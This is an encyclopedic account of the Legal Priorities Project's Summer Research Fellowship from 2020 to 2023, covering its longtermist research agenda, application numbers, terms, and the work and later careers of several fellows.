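# The Legal Priorities Project's Summer Research Fellowship, 2021 to 2023

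## The Legal Priorities Project and the years the fellowship ran

The Summer Research Fellowship was a paid programme for early-career legal researchers. Each fellow spent about two to three months working under a more senior researcher on a legal question about the long-term future or catastrophes that could cut it short. The Legal Priorities Project (LPP), a research nonprofit with roots at Harvard Law School, ran a small pilot in 2020 and full editions in 2021 and 2023. LPP has since become the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI).

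Most of the available information about the fellowship comes from LPP's own posts and reviews. The main outside account is *Existential Advocacy* (Bliss, 2024). John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, sat in on LPP's meetings for five months in 2021 and 2022 and interviewed 53 people in and around the field, including some summer fellows. Bliss was only partly an outsider, though. The article describes Bliss's move from observer to active participant in the group's strategy discussions, and LPP listed Bliss as a senior research fellow on a one-year residency. The article is a good guide to how people at LPP reasoned, but weaker evidence of how well their programmes worked.

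### How LPP began

The idea for the Legal Priorities Project came out of the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in autumn 2018. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and explicit comparison to try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. In its launch post, the project named Christoph Winter as its leader. Winter held positions at Harvard and at ITAM, a university in Mexico City. The other founding members were Cullen O'Keefe, who worked at the AI company OpenAI, Eric Martínez of MIT, and Jonas Schuett of Goethe University Frankfurt.

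Accounts of the founding year differ. LawAI now dates its beginnings to 2019, when Winter and Martínez launched the project with help from O'Keefe and Schuett (who now goes by Jonas Freund). Bliss gives 2020. The dates are compatible if the idea came in 2018, work started in 2019 and LPP went public in 2020.

Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, provided LPP's first funding in two rounds, on the advice of Effective Giving, an organisation that helps wealthy donors choose what to fund. The EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* page dates LPP's launch post to 30 August 2020. By then the team had already registered as a US charity, hosted a seminar at Harvard Law School and organised its first summer fellowship.

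One reader of the launch post suggested recruiting new law graduates whose firms had delayed their start dates because of the pandemic. LPP replied that it was limiting its search for collaborators because it first wanted to establish the new field's reputation with a base of good work.

### Legal priorities research, longtermism and existential risk

"Legal priorities research" is LPP's own term for working out which problems legal scholars should study to do the most good, and then studying them. In an interview for Hear This Idea's *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021), Winter explained that the aim is to use law to tackle the biggest problems in the world, not the biggest problems within law. A typical question is which legal strategies, including litigation, should take priority if the goal is to prevent a catastrophic pandemic.

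LPP made such comparisons using three criteria from effective altruism, which Bliss sets out: importance (how many people a problem affects and how badly), neglect (how little attention it already gets), and tractability (how feasible it is to address). When a reader asked why nuclear war was not on its list, LPP replied publicly that it was considering the topic, but that nuclear security might be less neglected than the areas it had chosen.

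Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The usual argument is that people who have yet to be born could vastly outnumber those alive today, and that their welfare matters too. This raises the legal questions of whether constitutions should protect people who will live a century or more from now, and whether such clauses achieve anything. Winter told the podcast that 81 constitutions in force protect future generations. Some of that protection exists only on paper. Nigeria and South Sudan, for instance, never created the funds their constitutions provided for. Winter thought the strongest practical protection came from clauses that grew out of environmental rights, as in Germany and Brazil, and guessed that the best strategy might be to tie the rights of future people to rights that living people already hold. A 2021 decision that Bliss cites gives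 this some support. In it, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a national climate law and invoked a duty of care towards future generations.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Winter's example of a legal question in this area was whether existing criminal law might already reach someone who builds dangerous AI. If an arsonist burns down a house with a stranger inside, and the stranger survives, many would expect extra punishment because the fire put a real person in danger. Even if the house was empty, the law may still punish the arsonist for taking the chance that somebody was there. Winter suggested that the same logic might cover a developer of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution,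 who did not first make sure that it would not go horribly wrong. Nobody would need to know in advance who the victims would be. Winter offered this only as a suggestion about how far an old doctrine could extend.

Longtermism and concern about existential risk often go together, but neither requires the other. Several advocates Bliss interviewed pointed out that an extinction-level catastrophe would kill people who are alive now, which is reason enough to prevent it, and that precautions against the worst disasters also help against smaller ones. Winter said that setting priorities in legal research does not depend on longtermism, provided scholars are open about their assumptions.

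The case for this work depends heavily on those assumptions. Bliss reports that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, while William MacAskill, another leading longtermist, gives a much lower figure, probably under one per cent. Both are educated guesses. Two people who agree on every moral question could still disagree by a factor of more than ten about how much this work matters. Bliss also reports a different objection from critics outside the movement, who say it draws attention away from existing injustice and suffering.

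### The research agenda of January 2021

LPP published its research agenda on 6 January 2021, a few weeks later than it had hoped. Winter (2021), in *Legal priorities research*, writing with nine co-authors, began with the case that choosing among causes is both important and neglected in legal scholarship, then set out the group's philosophical foundations and its method. The second part covered four focus areas, with suggested projects and a guide to the literature for each:

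- artificial intelligence
- synthetic biology, where the worry is engineered organisms such as new pathogens
- institutional design, or how to build institutions that make better decisions
- meta-research, the study of research itself

The last part covered two areas for further engagement, space governance and animal law. Winter, Schuett and colleagues argued that longtermists and animal lawyers were ignoring each other, and that both were wrong to do so.

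When it launched in August 2020, LPP listed extreme risks from climate change as a focus area and did not mention meta-research. By January 2021 it had added meta-research to the list and dropped climate change. A 2021 fellow's project later led to an extra chapter on climate change.

Law professors might have chosen differently. In a survey by Martínez and Winter, they rated constitutional and environmental law as the most promising ways to protect future generations. They even rated environmental law above law as a whole, which makes little sense, since law as a whole includes environmental law. Winter told Hear This Idea that the result called for some caution, and speculated that the respondents had committed the conjunction fallacy, judging a specific case more likely than the general one that contains it. Winter also offered a more charitable reason for their confidence in climate work,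 which was that people know far more about how to limit climate change than about how to make advanced AI safe.

### The editions and their applicants

The Legal Priorities Project published the figures below for 2020 and 2021 in a March 2023 review of its programmes. The acceptance rates are calculated from those figures.

| Year | Applicants | Fellows | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (pilot) | 72 | 6 | 8.3% |
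| 2021 | 148 | 15, from ten countries | 10.1% |
| 2022 | no edition reported | – | – |
| 2023 | 864 | no figure given (5–10 planned) | – |

Applications doubled between the pilot and the 2021 edition, but the number of places grew faster, so the fellowship became slightly easier to get into. The share of applicants from what LPP counted as the world's top 20 law schools fell from 63 per cent in 2020 to 24 per cent in 2021. Their number fell from about 45 to about 36, while the number of applicants from everywhere else rose from roughly 27 to 112. LPP did not explain the change, but it would be expected if news of the pilot, which LPP held before its public launch, had spread mostly through the founders' own networks.

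The increase in 2023 was much larger. In a comment under its call for applications, the Legal Priorities Project (2023) reported 864 applicants, nearly six times the 2021 figure, including 122 from the United States. It received this many despite a late start. Another commenter had warned that students at good law schools would have settled their summer plans well before late June. LPP agreed, and said it had known this and decided to take the risk.

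It is less clear how many of the 864 applicants became fellows. In its annual report for 2022, the Legal Priorities Project planned for five to ten, fewer than in 2021, so that staff could work more closely with each fellow. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that funds work on AI risk, recommended $75,000 for the 2023 fellowship. That would pay for seven full stipends at the advertised $10,000 each, if there was no other funding. If the plan held, the acceptance rate was between 0.6 and 1.2 per cent, which would make 2023 by far the most selective year.

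### What LPP ran in 2022

Neither of LPP's reviews lists a 2022 fellowship. The programme review covers 2020 and 2021, then plans for future editions, and the annual report covers a summer institute, a writing competition, a conference and a workshop. LPP gave no reason for the gap. It reported that the equivalent of 1.1 full-time staff handled all of its events and outreach that year, and that money for the summer institute arrived only in late April, but it did not connect either fact to the fellowship.

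The biggest of the 2022 events was the Legal Priorities Summer Institute, a one-week course in Oxford for law and policy students and people early in their careers. It drew 473 applicants for 35 places, an acceptance rate of 7.4 per cent, and participants came from 18 countries. LPP reported that 113 applicants came from the world's top five law schools, but 94 of them were from Oxford, so the figure is better evidence of local interest than of the institute's reach among elite schools worldwide.

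The writing competition was about how cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies use to judge whether a regulation's benefits justify its costs, should account for catastrophic and existential risks. Six papers won prizes of $2,500 to $30,000. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former summer fellow, won first prize. (LPP's programme review lists Phillips-Robins in the 2020 cohort, but its annual report lists 2021.) The judges were not LPP staff and did not see entrants' names. LPP held the conference, on longtermism and the law, in June with the University of Hamburg. Amal Sethi, a 2021 fellow, co-hosted it, and LPP admitted 29 of the 67 researchers who applied.

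The summer institute was separate from the fellowship, though LPP called both summer programmes "flagship". The institute was a course in which participants heard talks on subjects such as catastrophic climate change and litigation over biological risks, joined discussions and took part in a career-planning workshop. Nearly half of its applicants were undergraduates. LPP aimed the fellowship mainly at graduate students and postdocs who could already do legal research. Each fellow worked on a single research project for eight to ten weeks, with talks and discussion groups as extras.

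The fellowship could produce a paper or a report, while the institute might change people's plans. Four months after the institute, one participant told LPP they had turned down a job at a corporate law firm to look for policy work, and another said they had started a working group on law and AI. LPP picked these answers from a larger set, so they show what was possible but are weak evidence about the typical participant.

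LPP designed the institute as an introduction for people with little previous exposure to its ideas, and 402 of the 473 applicants (85 per cent) had little or none. Yet these applicants got only 14 of the 35 places, while the 71 who already knew about longtermism got 21. The acceptance rate was about 30 per cent for the better-informed applicants and 3.5 per cent for newcomers, perhaps because the better-informed applicants were stronger in other ways.

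## Eligibility, pay, location and supervision

Between the 2021 and 2023 editions, LPP narrowed the fellowship to AI and stopped relying on applicants to bring their own topics. The 2023 terms in the table below come from that year's call for applications, except the cohort size, which comes from LPP's earlier plan. The original 2021 call does not seem to be publicly available, so the 2021 terms come from the programme review LPP published two years later. Parts of that review describe the fellowship in general, so some details may not be specific to 2021.

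| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 8–10 weeks | 8–12 weeks between July and October |
| Main applicants | Graduate law students, PhD candidates, postdocs | JD and LLM students, PhD candidates, postdocs |
| Undergraduates | Those approaching the final year of a five-year law degree | Those entering the final year of a five-year law degree |
| Subject | Longtermist legal research | Law and existential risk from AI, with rare exceptions |
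| Topic | Usually the applicant's own proposal | Chosen from LPP's list |
| Stipend | Amount not stated | $10,000 |
| Location | Not stated | Remote, from any country |
| Fellows | 15 | 5–10 planned |

### Who could apply and how LPP chose

The eligibility rules barely changed. A JD is the standard US law degree, which students take after a first degree in another subject, and an LLM is a master's in law. In many other countries people study law as undergraduates, which probably explains the exception for students on five-year courses. By their final year, they may have as much legal training as an American JD student.

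In its 2023 call, the Legal Priorities Project asked for people who wrote very well, thought critically and could direct their own research with limited supervision. Applicants did not need experience of AI but had to be willing to engage with the idea that it poses an existential risk. LPP particularly wanted people who were considering a career in reducing such risks. The call was somewhat more open than LPP's plan from earlier that year, which described the fellowship as one for researchers "already familiar with longtermism".

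Selection had two stages. Applicants first filled in an online form, attached a CV and, if they wished, added writing samples on any subject. The form had four questions:

- How familiar are you with the debate about existential risk from AI?
- Why do you want to research how law can reduce that risk, what are the difficulties, and what could your background contribute?
- Which topics would you like to work on, and why?
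- Which careers are you considering, and how would the fellowship help?

Each answer could be up to 750 characters, or roughly 120 words. LPP told applicants it was not looking for perfect essays. The second stage was one or two short online interviews. LPP assessed applications as they arrived, aimed to send interview invitations within two weeks, and offered faster decisions to students who needed to finish before their classes resumed.

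The questions were mostly about motives, interests and plans, so LPP had to judge legal ability from the CV, the interviews and any writing samples applicants chose to send. This format was quick for applicants but may have made the initial screening difficult. With 864 applicants, the four answers alone could have totalled 2.6 million characters, and the call did not explain how LPP would weigh them.

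### Pay, hours and location

The $10,000 stipend covered the whole fellowship, however long it lasted. That came to $1,250 a week for an eight-week stay and about $830 a week for a twelve-week one. The call did not adjust the amount for the cost of living either, so the stipend would have bought much more in some countries than in others.

The work was full-time with flexible hours. LPP would consider exceptional candidates who could only work part-time over a longer period, and students whose classes resumed during the fellowship could finish it part-time. In exceptional cases, a fellow could start off-season or in the winter.

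Much less is known about the 2021 terms. One fellow wrote in anonymous feedback that the stipend was surprisingly generous, but the cohort came from ten countries, and "generous" could mean very different sums to different people. Fellows probably worked remotely, although the evidence for this is indirect. LPP described itself in early 2023 as a fully remote team, and *EA Updates for September 2021* (DavidNash, 2021) listed a virtual talk that LPP was organising on 3 September 2021.

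### Supervision and the rest of the programme

Under the 2023 terms, fellows picked a topic, settled the exact research question at the start of the fellowship and led the work. LPP's researchers mentored them and helped them decide what to produce, such as a report, a law review article or a blog post. LPP also expected fellows to attend regular meetings, present their research occasionally and comment on other people's work. In the call, LPP did not say how often the meetings would take place or name any supervisors.

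According to the Legal Priorities Project, the 2021 fellows organised weekly discussion groups on AI, biological risks, meta-research, institutional design and space governance. Fellows and staff also ran sessions on research methods, good practice and productivity software, which one fellow credited with a "remarkable impact" on their time management. An adviser from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours led a workshop on career planning, and senior researchers held question-and-answer sessions on longtermism and on how to set priorities in legal research.

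Fellows seem to have had a good deal of independence. When asked what had surprised them, one fellow mentioned how much freedom they had to pursue their research, and another mentioned the flat hierarchies. A fellow from the 2020 pilot described more hands-on help, including research assistants, regular meetings, follow-ups and individual support when needed. These are single comments that LPP chose to publish, so they do not show how much time a typical fellow spent with a supervisor.

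LPP wanted to supervise fellows more closely in 2023 but still advertised for people who could work with little supervision. These aims are compatible if supervisors mostly helped fellows choose their question and the form of their output, and left them to do the legal research themselves.

### From fellows' own topics to LPP's list

In 2020 and 2021 LPP encouraged applicants to propose a research topic, and most of those it accepted worked on that topic, though they could switch to another. LawAI's *José Jaime Villalobos*, a short profile of a 2021 fellow, describes how Villalobos started with the limits of collective decision-making about existential risks and then moved on to impact litigation, which means bringing lawsuits to change policy well beyond the case at hand.

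For later editions, the Legal Priorities Project planned to have fellows choose projects from a list drawn up with partner organisations. It said the aim was to make relevant decision-makers more likely to use the research, but gave no figures on how often they had used earlier projects.

The reasoning is plausible, because a student writing a proposal usually has to guess what a regulator or judge would find useful. LPP had spent part of 2022 talking to policymakers, and said in its annual report that those conversations had improved its choice of research. A list let it pass on what it had learned. It should also have made supervision easier, since LPP could pick subjects its staff knew well.

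A smaller cohort would also make supervision easier. LPP had the equivalent of 3.6 full-time researchers in 2022, so 15 fellows would mean about four per full-time researcher, compared with 1.4 to 2.8 for a cohort of five to ten. Hiring more supervisors would have been hard. In early 2022, LPP received 79 applications for four senior research positions but hired only one person, because most of the applicants were new to its priorities.

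The drawback is that a list can only contain what its writers have thought of. Villalobos's second topic is a good argument for the older design because LPP took up the project and later drew on it in its own work on biological risks. The extra agenda chapter on climate change also grew out of a fellow's project. Fellows with their own ideas might correct any mistakes LPP made about which questions mattered, whereas fellows working from a list would be more likely to repeat them.

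Free choice also suited people with research plans of their own. One 2021 fellow was grateful for the time to work on a paper they had wanted to write for years. This clearly benefited the fellow, but LPP's gain is less clear, because the fellow might eventually have written the paper anyway.

Which design was better depends partly on what LPP wanted from the programme. A list was probably better if the main product was research that officials could use within a year or two. But if LPP was also looking for future colleagues, using a list lost it some useful information, because a person's choice of problem reveals a lot about their judgment. The third question on the 2023 form, about preferred topics and the reasons for them, recovered a little of that information.

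In practice the list was less restrictive than the plan had suggested. The Legal Priorities Project called it non-exhaustive, let fellows refine the question, and in exceptional cases would accept a proposal about existential risk in one of its other focus areas. One item was a syllabus for a course on law and transformative AI. LawAI's fellow profile *Kevin Frazier* credits him with developing the first open-source syllabus on law and AI, but it does not give a year, so it is unclear whether the project came from the 2023 list.

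LawAI, the successor organisation, has since given fellows more say in what they research. In its next call, it had fellows and supervisors choose the research question together. In the current edition, the *Summer Research Fellowship (Legal Frontiers)*, applicants may suggest topics clearly connected to the institute's research priorities.

### Participant ratings

Fellows in the first two editions rated the programme highly. In 2020, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave it an average of 6.8 for how much they enjoyed it and 7 for whether they would recommend it to an interested peer. There were only six fellows, so the 6.8 could mean that one answered six and the rest answered seven.

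LPP asked a different question in 2021, on a different scale. Fellows gave an average of 4.5, on a scale from 1 to 5, for whether they were glad to have taken part. They also rated individual parts of the programme from -1 (harmful) to 2 (very valuable), and the Legal Priorities Project published these five scores:

| Part of the 2021 programme | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Session on LPP's theory of change (how it expected its work to reduce risks) | 1.67 |
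| Talks at the Legal Priorities Lab | 1.67 |
| One-to-one calls with LPP researchers | 1.63 |
| Closing event | 1.60 |
| One-to-one calls with other fellows | 1.55 |

The score for calls with researchers gives some support to the later plan for closer supervision, but the order of the five items means very little. If fellows answered in whole numbers, an average of 1.63 from a group of 15 or fewer requires exactly eight answers, and 1.55 requires eleven. If one person had answered a point higher or lower, the score for researcher calls would have moved by about 0.13, more than the gap between the first item and the fifth.

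LPP published these scores for the parts of the programme it presented as most valuable. The discussion groups, methods sessions and career workshop are not among those parts, so readers cannot tell whether fellows rated them lower or LPP did not ask about them. The published comments include one mild complaint, from a fellow who would have liked more community building among the fellows.

LPP collected this feedback anonymously, right after each programme ended. Anonymity makes criticism easier, but fellows who had just spent a summer with friendly colleagues may still have been generous. The ratings are good evidence that fellows liked the programme, but without a comparison group they cannot show whether it improved their research or changed their careers. Both of LPP's reviews came out before the 2023 edition, so they contain no ratings for the version with listed topics.

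### The late call in 2023 and the money behind it

A reader who had shown the call to a friend at law school complained that it came too late for law students. The friend thought most students could no longer commit to 8–12 weeks of full-time work. The reader worried that LPP was reducing the number and possibly the quality of applicants. LPP's writing competition the year before had followed a similar timetable, announced in June with a July deadline. The reader accepted that LPP might not control when its funding arrived, in which case the criticism applied partly to the funder.

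LPP agreed with the assessment and gave three reasons for going ahead. The funder had agreed to pay only if LPP found suitable applicants, so the worst outcome was some time wasted announcing and advertising the fellowship. People outside US law schools could also apply. And if the fellowship went well despite the late start, LPP expected early funding for future editions to be much easier to secure. LPP added that some causes of the delay had been outside its control. The EA Forum page now shows LPP's reply as anonymous, but the reply also appears on LPP's account page.

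The 122 applicants from the United States were only 14 per cent of the total, but nearly as many as had applied from all countries in 2021, so the size of the pool is not much of a worry. There is more reason to worry about its quality, because LPP did not say which law schools the 122 attended, and the students with the most attractive summer jobs were the least likely to apply.

The late call mattered more in 2023 than it would have two years earlier. According to its annual report, the Legal Priorities Project had decided to concentrate more on US law because it thought a US company was most likely to develop transformative AI if the technology arrived soon. Several of the listed topics were about US law, so the late call risked missing some of the people best placed to work on them.

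LPP did not name the funder that set the condition. It was probably Open Philanthropy, whose $75,000 grant was for LPP's "Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI", the exact name of the 2023 edition. However, the grant page has no date and does not mention a condition. Open Philanthropy also recommended a separate $170,000 grant to LPP, but it was for general support of LPP's work on AI and biological threats, so it fits LPP's description less well.

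In the call, LPP promised fellows $10,000 without mentioning that the funding was conditional. Applicants would have learned this only from the comments underneath. The risk to them was small, since LPP received so many applications that it was very likely to find a handful of suitable people.

Application deadlines later moved to much earlier in the year. The deadline for LawAI's next fellowship was 16 February. That fellowship was again remote, paid the same $10,000 and started between June and October. For the current edition, Effective Altruism's *Summer Research Fellowship, Legal Frontiers* lists a deadline of 29 January 2027 and a start date of 14 June.

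## What the 2021 fellows studied and what came of it

In its programme review, the Legal Priorities Project described the work or later activities of seven of the fifteen 2021 fellows. Their subjects ranged from AI strategy to American labour law. Alasdair Phillips-Robins may have been an eighth, but LPP has given conflicting years for his fellowship. Some projects became published articles, while others ended in internal reports that outsiders cannot read, which makes them much harder to judge.

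### AI strategy and competition law

Matthijs Maas studied disagreements among AI governance researchers about what to do next, a question that comes up before anyone drafts a law. The researchers often did not know which assumptions lay behind each other's choices. *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* (Maas, 2022) sorts their views into 15 "strategic perspectives". Each combines assumptions about technology and politics with an idea of what success would look like, historical analogies and a list of things to do now.

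Three of the perspectives are directly about regulation. "Anticipatory" means adopting policies now that explicitly address future transformative AI, which might include licensing rules for systems nobody has built yet. "Path-setting" means regulating today's AI in ways that set good precedents for later. "Adaptation-enabling" means keeping new institutions flexible, so that early rules do not hinder better ones. Other perspectives have less to do with law, such as helping one chosen developer build transformative AI first and safely. The fifteenth is left blank for any perspective Maas had not thought of.

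*Components of strategic clarity*, the second post in Maas's series, distinguished three things the field might need. Strategic clarity is a detailed understanding of the problem that leads to a plan. Strategic consensus means almost everyone shares the same plan. Strategic coherence requires only that different groups do not badly undermine each other. Maas thought several competing plans might be acceptable, or even preferable, as long as they were coherent.

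One reader identified with ten of the perspectives and thought people should more or less pursue them all. Maas agreed that a mixture made sense while so much was uncertain, but replied that some of the approaches conflict. For example, someone with an anticipatory view would talk openly to policymakers about artificial general intelligence, while supporters of some other approaches would rather avoid the subject. This is a good answer, and it shows why the map could be useful, since people will have trouble coordinating their plans if they cannot see where those plans conflict. Maas tentatively preferred a mixture, but would switch to delaying or preventing transformative AI if the chance of making it safe looked extremely low.

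Maas posted the introduction, also titled *Strategic perspectives on long-term AI governance*, on 2 July 2022. In it, Maas promised a detailed discussion of each perspective and four appendices, but the series stopped after the second post. When a reader asked about it, Maas said the rest would probably come out as a long report. In its annual report, the Legal Priorities Project said it planned a handbook with profiles of 15 approaches, plus two background reports on definitions and existing research. It later announced three reports on research and concepts in advanced AI governance, which seem closer to the background reports than to the handbook.

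The other AI project was about economic regulation. LPP's review gives the fellow's name as Marta Kartawik, but the name does not seem to appear elsewhere and may be a misprint. The fellow studied the role of competition agencies, which enforce the rules against monopolies and cartels, and whether regulators need a theory that applies across national borders. Competition law could help AI safety by stopping one company from gaining too much control over a powerful technology, but it could also hinder it if an agency treated an agreement between rivals to slow down as collusion. LPP did not report what the fellow concluded or mention a publication.

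### Lawsuits and biological risk

Lawyers who bring impact litigation usually start with the change they want, then look for a client, a court and facts that could produce it. A win can set a precedent for later cases, and even the threat of liability may make companies or governments more careful.

Lawsuits are an awkward way to address existential risk because courts usually want a claimant who has suffered a concrete harm or soon will, and these lawsuits would aim to prevent a harm that has never happened. José Jaime Villalobos began studying the problem partway through the fellowship and finished an internal report on it in 2022, after joining LPP's staff. Because the report is internal, the kinds of lawsuit Villalobos thought were promising are not publicly known.

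According to LPP, the report informed a later project on litigation strategies to reduce biological risks. Laurens Prins, LPP's head of legal strategies, led its work on these risks and began by interviewing experts in the field. From the interviews, Prins listed the main risk factors, ten intermediate objectives that could help, and the people and organisations that would have to act. Prins then surveyed experts in science, public health, pharmaceuticals, law, policy and grantmaking, who ranked the items by how much they could reduce the risk.

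This is an example of what Bliss calls the "priorities methodology", in which advocates use formal procedures to choose their goals and strategies and try to limit their own cognitive biases. Working in this order makes sense because a lawyer who starts with lawsuits will probably find problems that suit lawsuits, whether or not they are the most important ones. The order also suggests that Villalobos's report influenced LPP's choice of legal tools more than its choice of targets, which came from the experts.

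LPP planned to keep the results of this work internal too. *Post mortem McGill EA x Law presents existential advocacy*, a write-up of a talk by Bliss, mentions that litigators were looking into liability as a way to reduce some of the worst biological risks. LPP's reviews do not mention any lawsuit resulting from the project.

Villalobos also worked with Maas and Winter on a paper arguing that states already have a duty under international law to mitigate existential risk. The argument could help future litigants, because a claimant normally has to show that the defendant breached a duty. Litigants would still have to get a court to enforce the duty against a government.

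### Extreme climate change

Daniel Bertram studied legal frameworks for extreme climate change, meaning the less likely but far more destructive outcomes of warming. A legal system could be reasonably well prepared for the warming most scientists expect and still have no plan for much worse warming.

LPP's founders had been interested in climate law before. In an undated discussion paper, *Legal Research Priorities in Climate Change*, Condon, Winter and Schuett analysed the field as a possible priority and identified areas within it for research. They took the idea from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, which had drawn up its own agenda of the research likely to do the most good over the long term. Bertram's project returned to a subject that LPP had left out of its 2021 agenda.

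The work became a new chapter for the agenda, but it is unclear when LPP published it. The annual report's summary lists a new agenda chapter among the publications of 2022, but Bertram's chapter is marked "upcoming" in the report's detailed list. It was also still unpublished according to the programme review of March 2023. A chapter like this is mainly useful if other researchers take up its questions, and by 2023 LPP was moving its own staff towards AI.

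### Unions and electoral districts

Colin Bradley's two articles had the most prestigious publishers of any fellowship work in LPP's review and were among the furthest from LPP's usual subjects.

Until 2018, American public-sector unions could charge non-members a "fair-share" fee for representing them, as long as the money did not pay for political activity. In *Janus v. AFSCME*, the Supreme Court ruled that these fees forced people to support political speech and so violated the First Amendment. The decision upset labour arrangements in more than twenty states. In *Solidarity, Legitimacy, and the Janus Double Bind*, Bradley (2022) argued that the Court should have recognised the state's interest in helping people organise and weighed it against the objector's rights.

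Bradley argues that when judges balance one right against another, the losers will accept the result only if they trust the system and their fellow citizens. People build that trust partly by organising together in unions, churches, political parties or tenants' groups. A decision that weakens unions therefore also weakens the trust that courts need to balance rights, which is the "double bind" of the title.

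Bradley pointed to *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* as a better model. In that case, a company's owners objected on religious grounds to insuring some forms of contraception. The Court recognised important interests on both sides, then looked for a way for employees to get the coverage without the owners having to provide it. In *Janus*, the Court could have let sincere objectors opt out of the fee. Unions might have redirected the objectors' money to another organisation, so that nobody would object just to save money. The wider argument depends on the empirical claim that organising builds trust well beyond the group itself, and people who doubt this will find the double bind less worrying.

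The second article is about how states should draw their legislative districts. They could give each district the same number of residents, or the same number of citizens old enough to vote. In *The Petition Clause and the Constitutional Mandate of Total-Population Apportionment*, Bradley defended counting all residents. Earlier defences relied mainly on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, while Bradley relied on the First Amendment right to petition the government. If every resident has that right, every resident should have equal access to a representative, and a representative with twice as many constituents has, on average, half as much time for each.

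Both articles fit LPP's focus on institutional design only loosely, and neither abstract mentions existential risk or future generations. The union article is the less relevant of the two. Its connection would have to be that a more trusting democracy copes better with long-term problems. The article on districts is somewhat closer, because it is about people who live under a government but cannot vote for it, and future people are in a similar position. But its main argument does not transfer well to future people, because they cannot petition anyone and do not live in any district.

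### Future generations in American government

Phillips-Robins studied how American democracy could represent the interests of future generations, a question much closer to the centre of LPP's agenda. LPP says the fellowship inspired the paper that won first prize in its 2022 writing competition. LPP gives two dates for the fellowship, 2020 and 2021. The earlier date may be the better guess, because it comes from a list arranged by cohort, while LPP mentions 2021 in passing.

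The winning paper, *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, was about government agencies rather than elections. When an agency compares the costs and benefits of a rule, it normally multiplies the harm the rule would prevent by the probability of that harm. Nobody has a reliable probability for a catastrophe that has never happened, but an agency that leaves the catastrophe out of its calculation is in effect treating the probability as zero. Requiring officials to take such harms into account gives some protection to future people, who cannot vote.

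The prize is better evidence of quality than most of what LPP reports about its fellows, because the judges did not know whose work they were reading. The judges included Benjamin Eidelson of Harvard Law School and Rich Theroux, a retired senior economist from the US government office that reviews federal regulations. Second prize went to papers by Daniel Farber and Michael Livermore, both law professors. It is harder to tell whether the paper affected policy. LPP warned that timing and coordination problems might have reduced the impact of the competition's results.

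### The Hamburg forum and the experiments with judges

Amal Sethi's main known contribution was the 2022 forum on longtermism and the law, which LPP says Sethi decided to run after encountering longtermist ideas during the fellowship. The forum reached more senior people than the fellowship did, with professors of various ranks making up more than a third of the applicants. Thirty people took part, and on average they rated their likelihood of recommending it to a colleague at 8.9 out of 10.

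*Verfassungsblog*, an academic website on constitutional law, published a selection of the contributions. Christoph Bublitz and Winter proposed a decision rule called *in dubio pro futura*, or "when in doubt, favour the future", which echoes the criminal law principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Andrew Stawasz and Jeff Sebo wrote about connecting longtermism with animal law.

Eight months later, LPP asked participants what had come of the forum. One reported using feedback from it to improve a co-written paper on human rights and AI safety, which a journal had since accepted. Another had turned two blog posts into full papers. A participant finishing a PhD had added some ideas to the introduction and footnotes but had not fundamentally changed the research. LPP concluded that the forum had probably covered too many subjects and said it would consider narrower events, for example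 on regulating catastrophic risks from large language models.

Piotr Bystranowski continued to work with LPP on experiments with real judges. The researchers planned to divide the judges into groups and give each group the same cases about catastrophic risks, such as pandemics, AI and climate change, but different laws to apply. If the groups were otherwise similar, differences in their decisions would show which laws made judges more willing to act against a risk. The researchers also wanted to know how likely judges were to intervene in decisions by the executive.

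This is a sensible way to test a law before passing it, although judges may be bolder in an experiment than in a real case against a government. The studies also cannot show whether the decisions would make a catastrophe less likely. They were still in progress in spring 2023. LPP did not say what Bystranowski had worked on during the fellowship.

### How much credit the fellowship deserves

LPP chose these examples, and presumably chose good ones. LPP's review does not cover what the other eight fellows produced or did next, so the examples may not be typical of the cohort.

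Even the fellows LPP did mention might have produced their work without the fellowship. The Stanford article is the clearest case in which the fellowship made only a modest difference. In the author's note, Bradley writes that the article was "conceived and originally drafted" in a seminar at New York University in the academic year 2020–21, and thanks LPP and the German Academic Exchange Service for their support. The fellowship probably helped Bradley revise and finish the article. It may have contributed more to the union article, which came out in January 2022, only a few months after the fellowship. There, Bradley thanks LPP's staff and does not trace the idea to an earlier seminar.

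Maas was already an experienced researcher, with a PhD on AI governance and more than two years of conversations behind the project. Maas credits the support of LPP, "especially the 2021 Summer Research Fellowship", and of a team at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. This is stronger evidence than LPP's own description because it comes from the person who did the work. It suggests that the fellowship helped a good deal with a project Maas might well have pursued anyway.

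The case for the fellowship is stronger with Villalobos, who found a new subject during the summer and continued with it as an LPP employee. According to LawAI, Villalobos has since become multilateral governance lead at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. One summer probably doesn't explain all of that, but the change of topic happened during the fellowship. Sethi's forum is also a good example, if LPP is right about what inspired it.

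The fellowship may have been especially useful for recruitment. Maas was the one person LPP hired in its difficult 2022 search for senior researchers, and an employer learns far more about someone over a summer than in a few interviews. Maas's profile lists a later position as senior research fellow at LawAI, so the appointment continued after LPP changed its name. The wider field probably gained less than LPP did, because Maas was already working on AI governance at Cambridge.

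Some fellows told LPP that the summer had changed how they saw their careers. One had felt bound to the field of their PhD and now saw other possibilities, and another was considering designing a university module on legal priorities. They wrote this right after the programme, so these were mostly hopes. A better test would be to compare the fellows' careers a few years later with those of applicants who only just missed out. LPP turned down 133 people in 2021, but its reviews contain no such comparison. With only fifteen fellows, one or two unusually successful careers could change the result, but the comparison would still be more informative than a list of successes.

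## Why the 2023 fellowship was about AI

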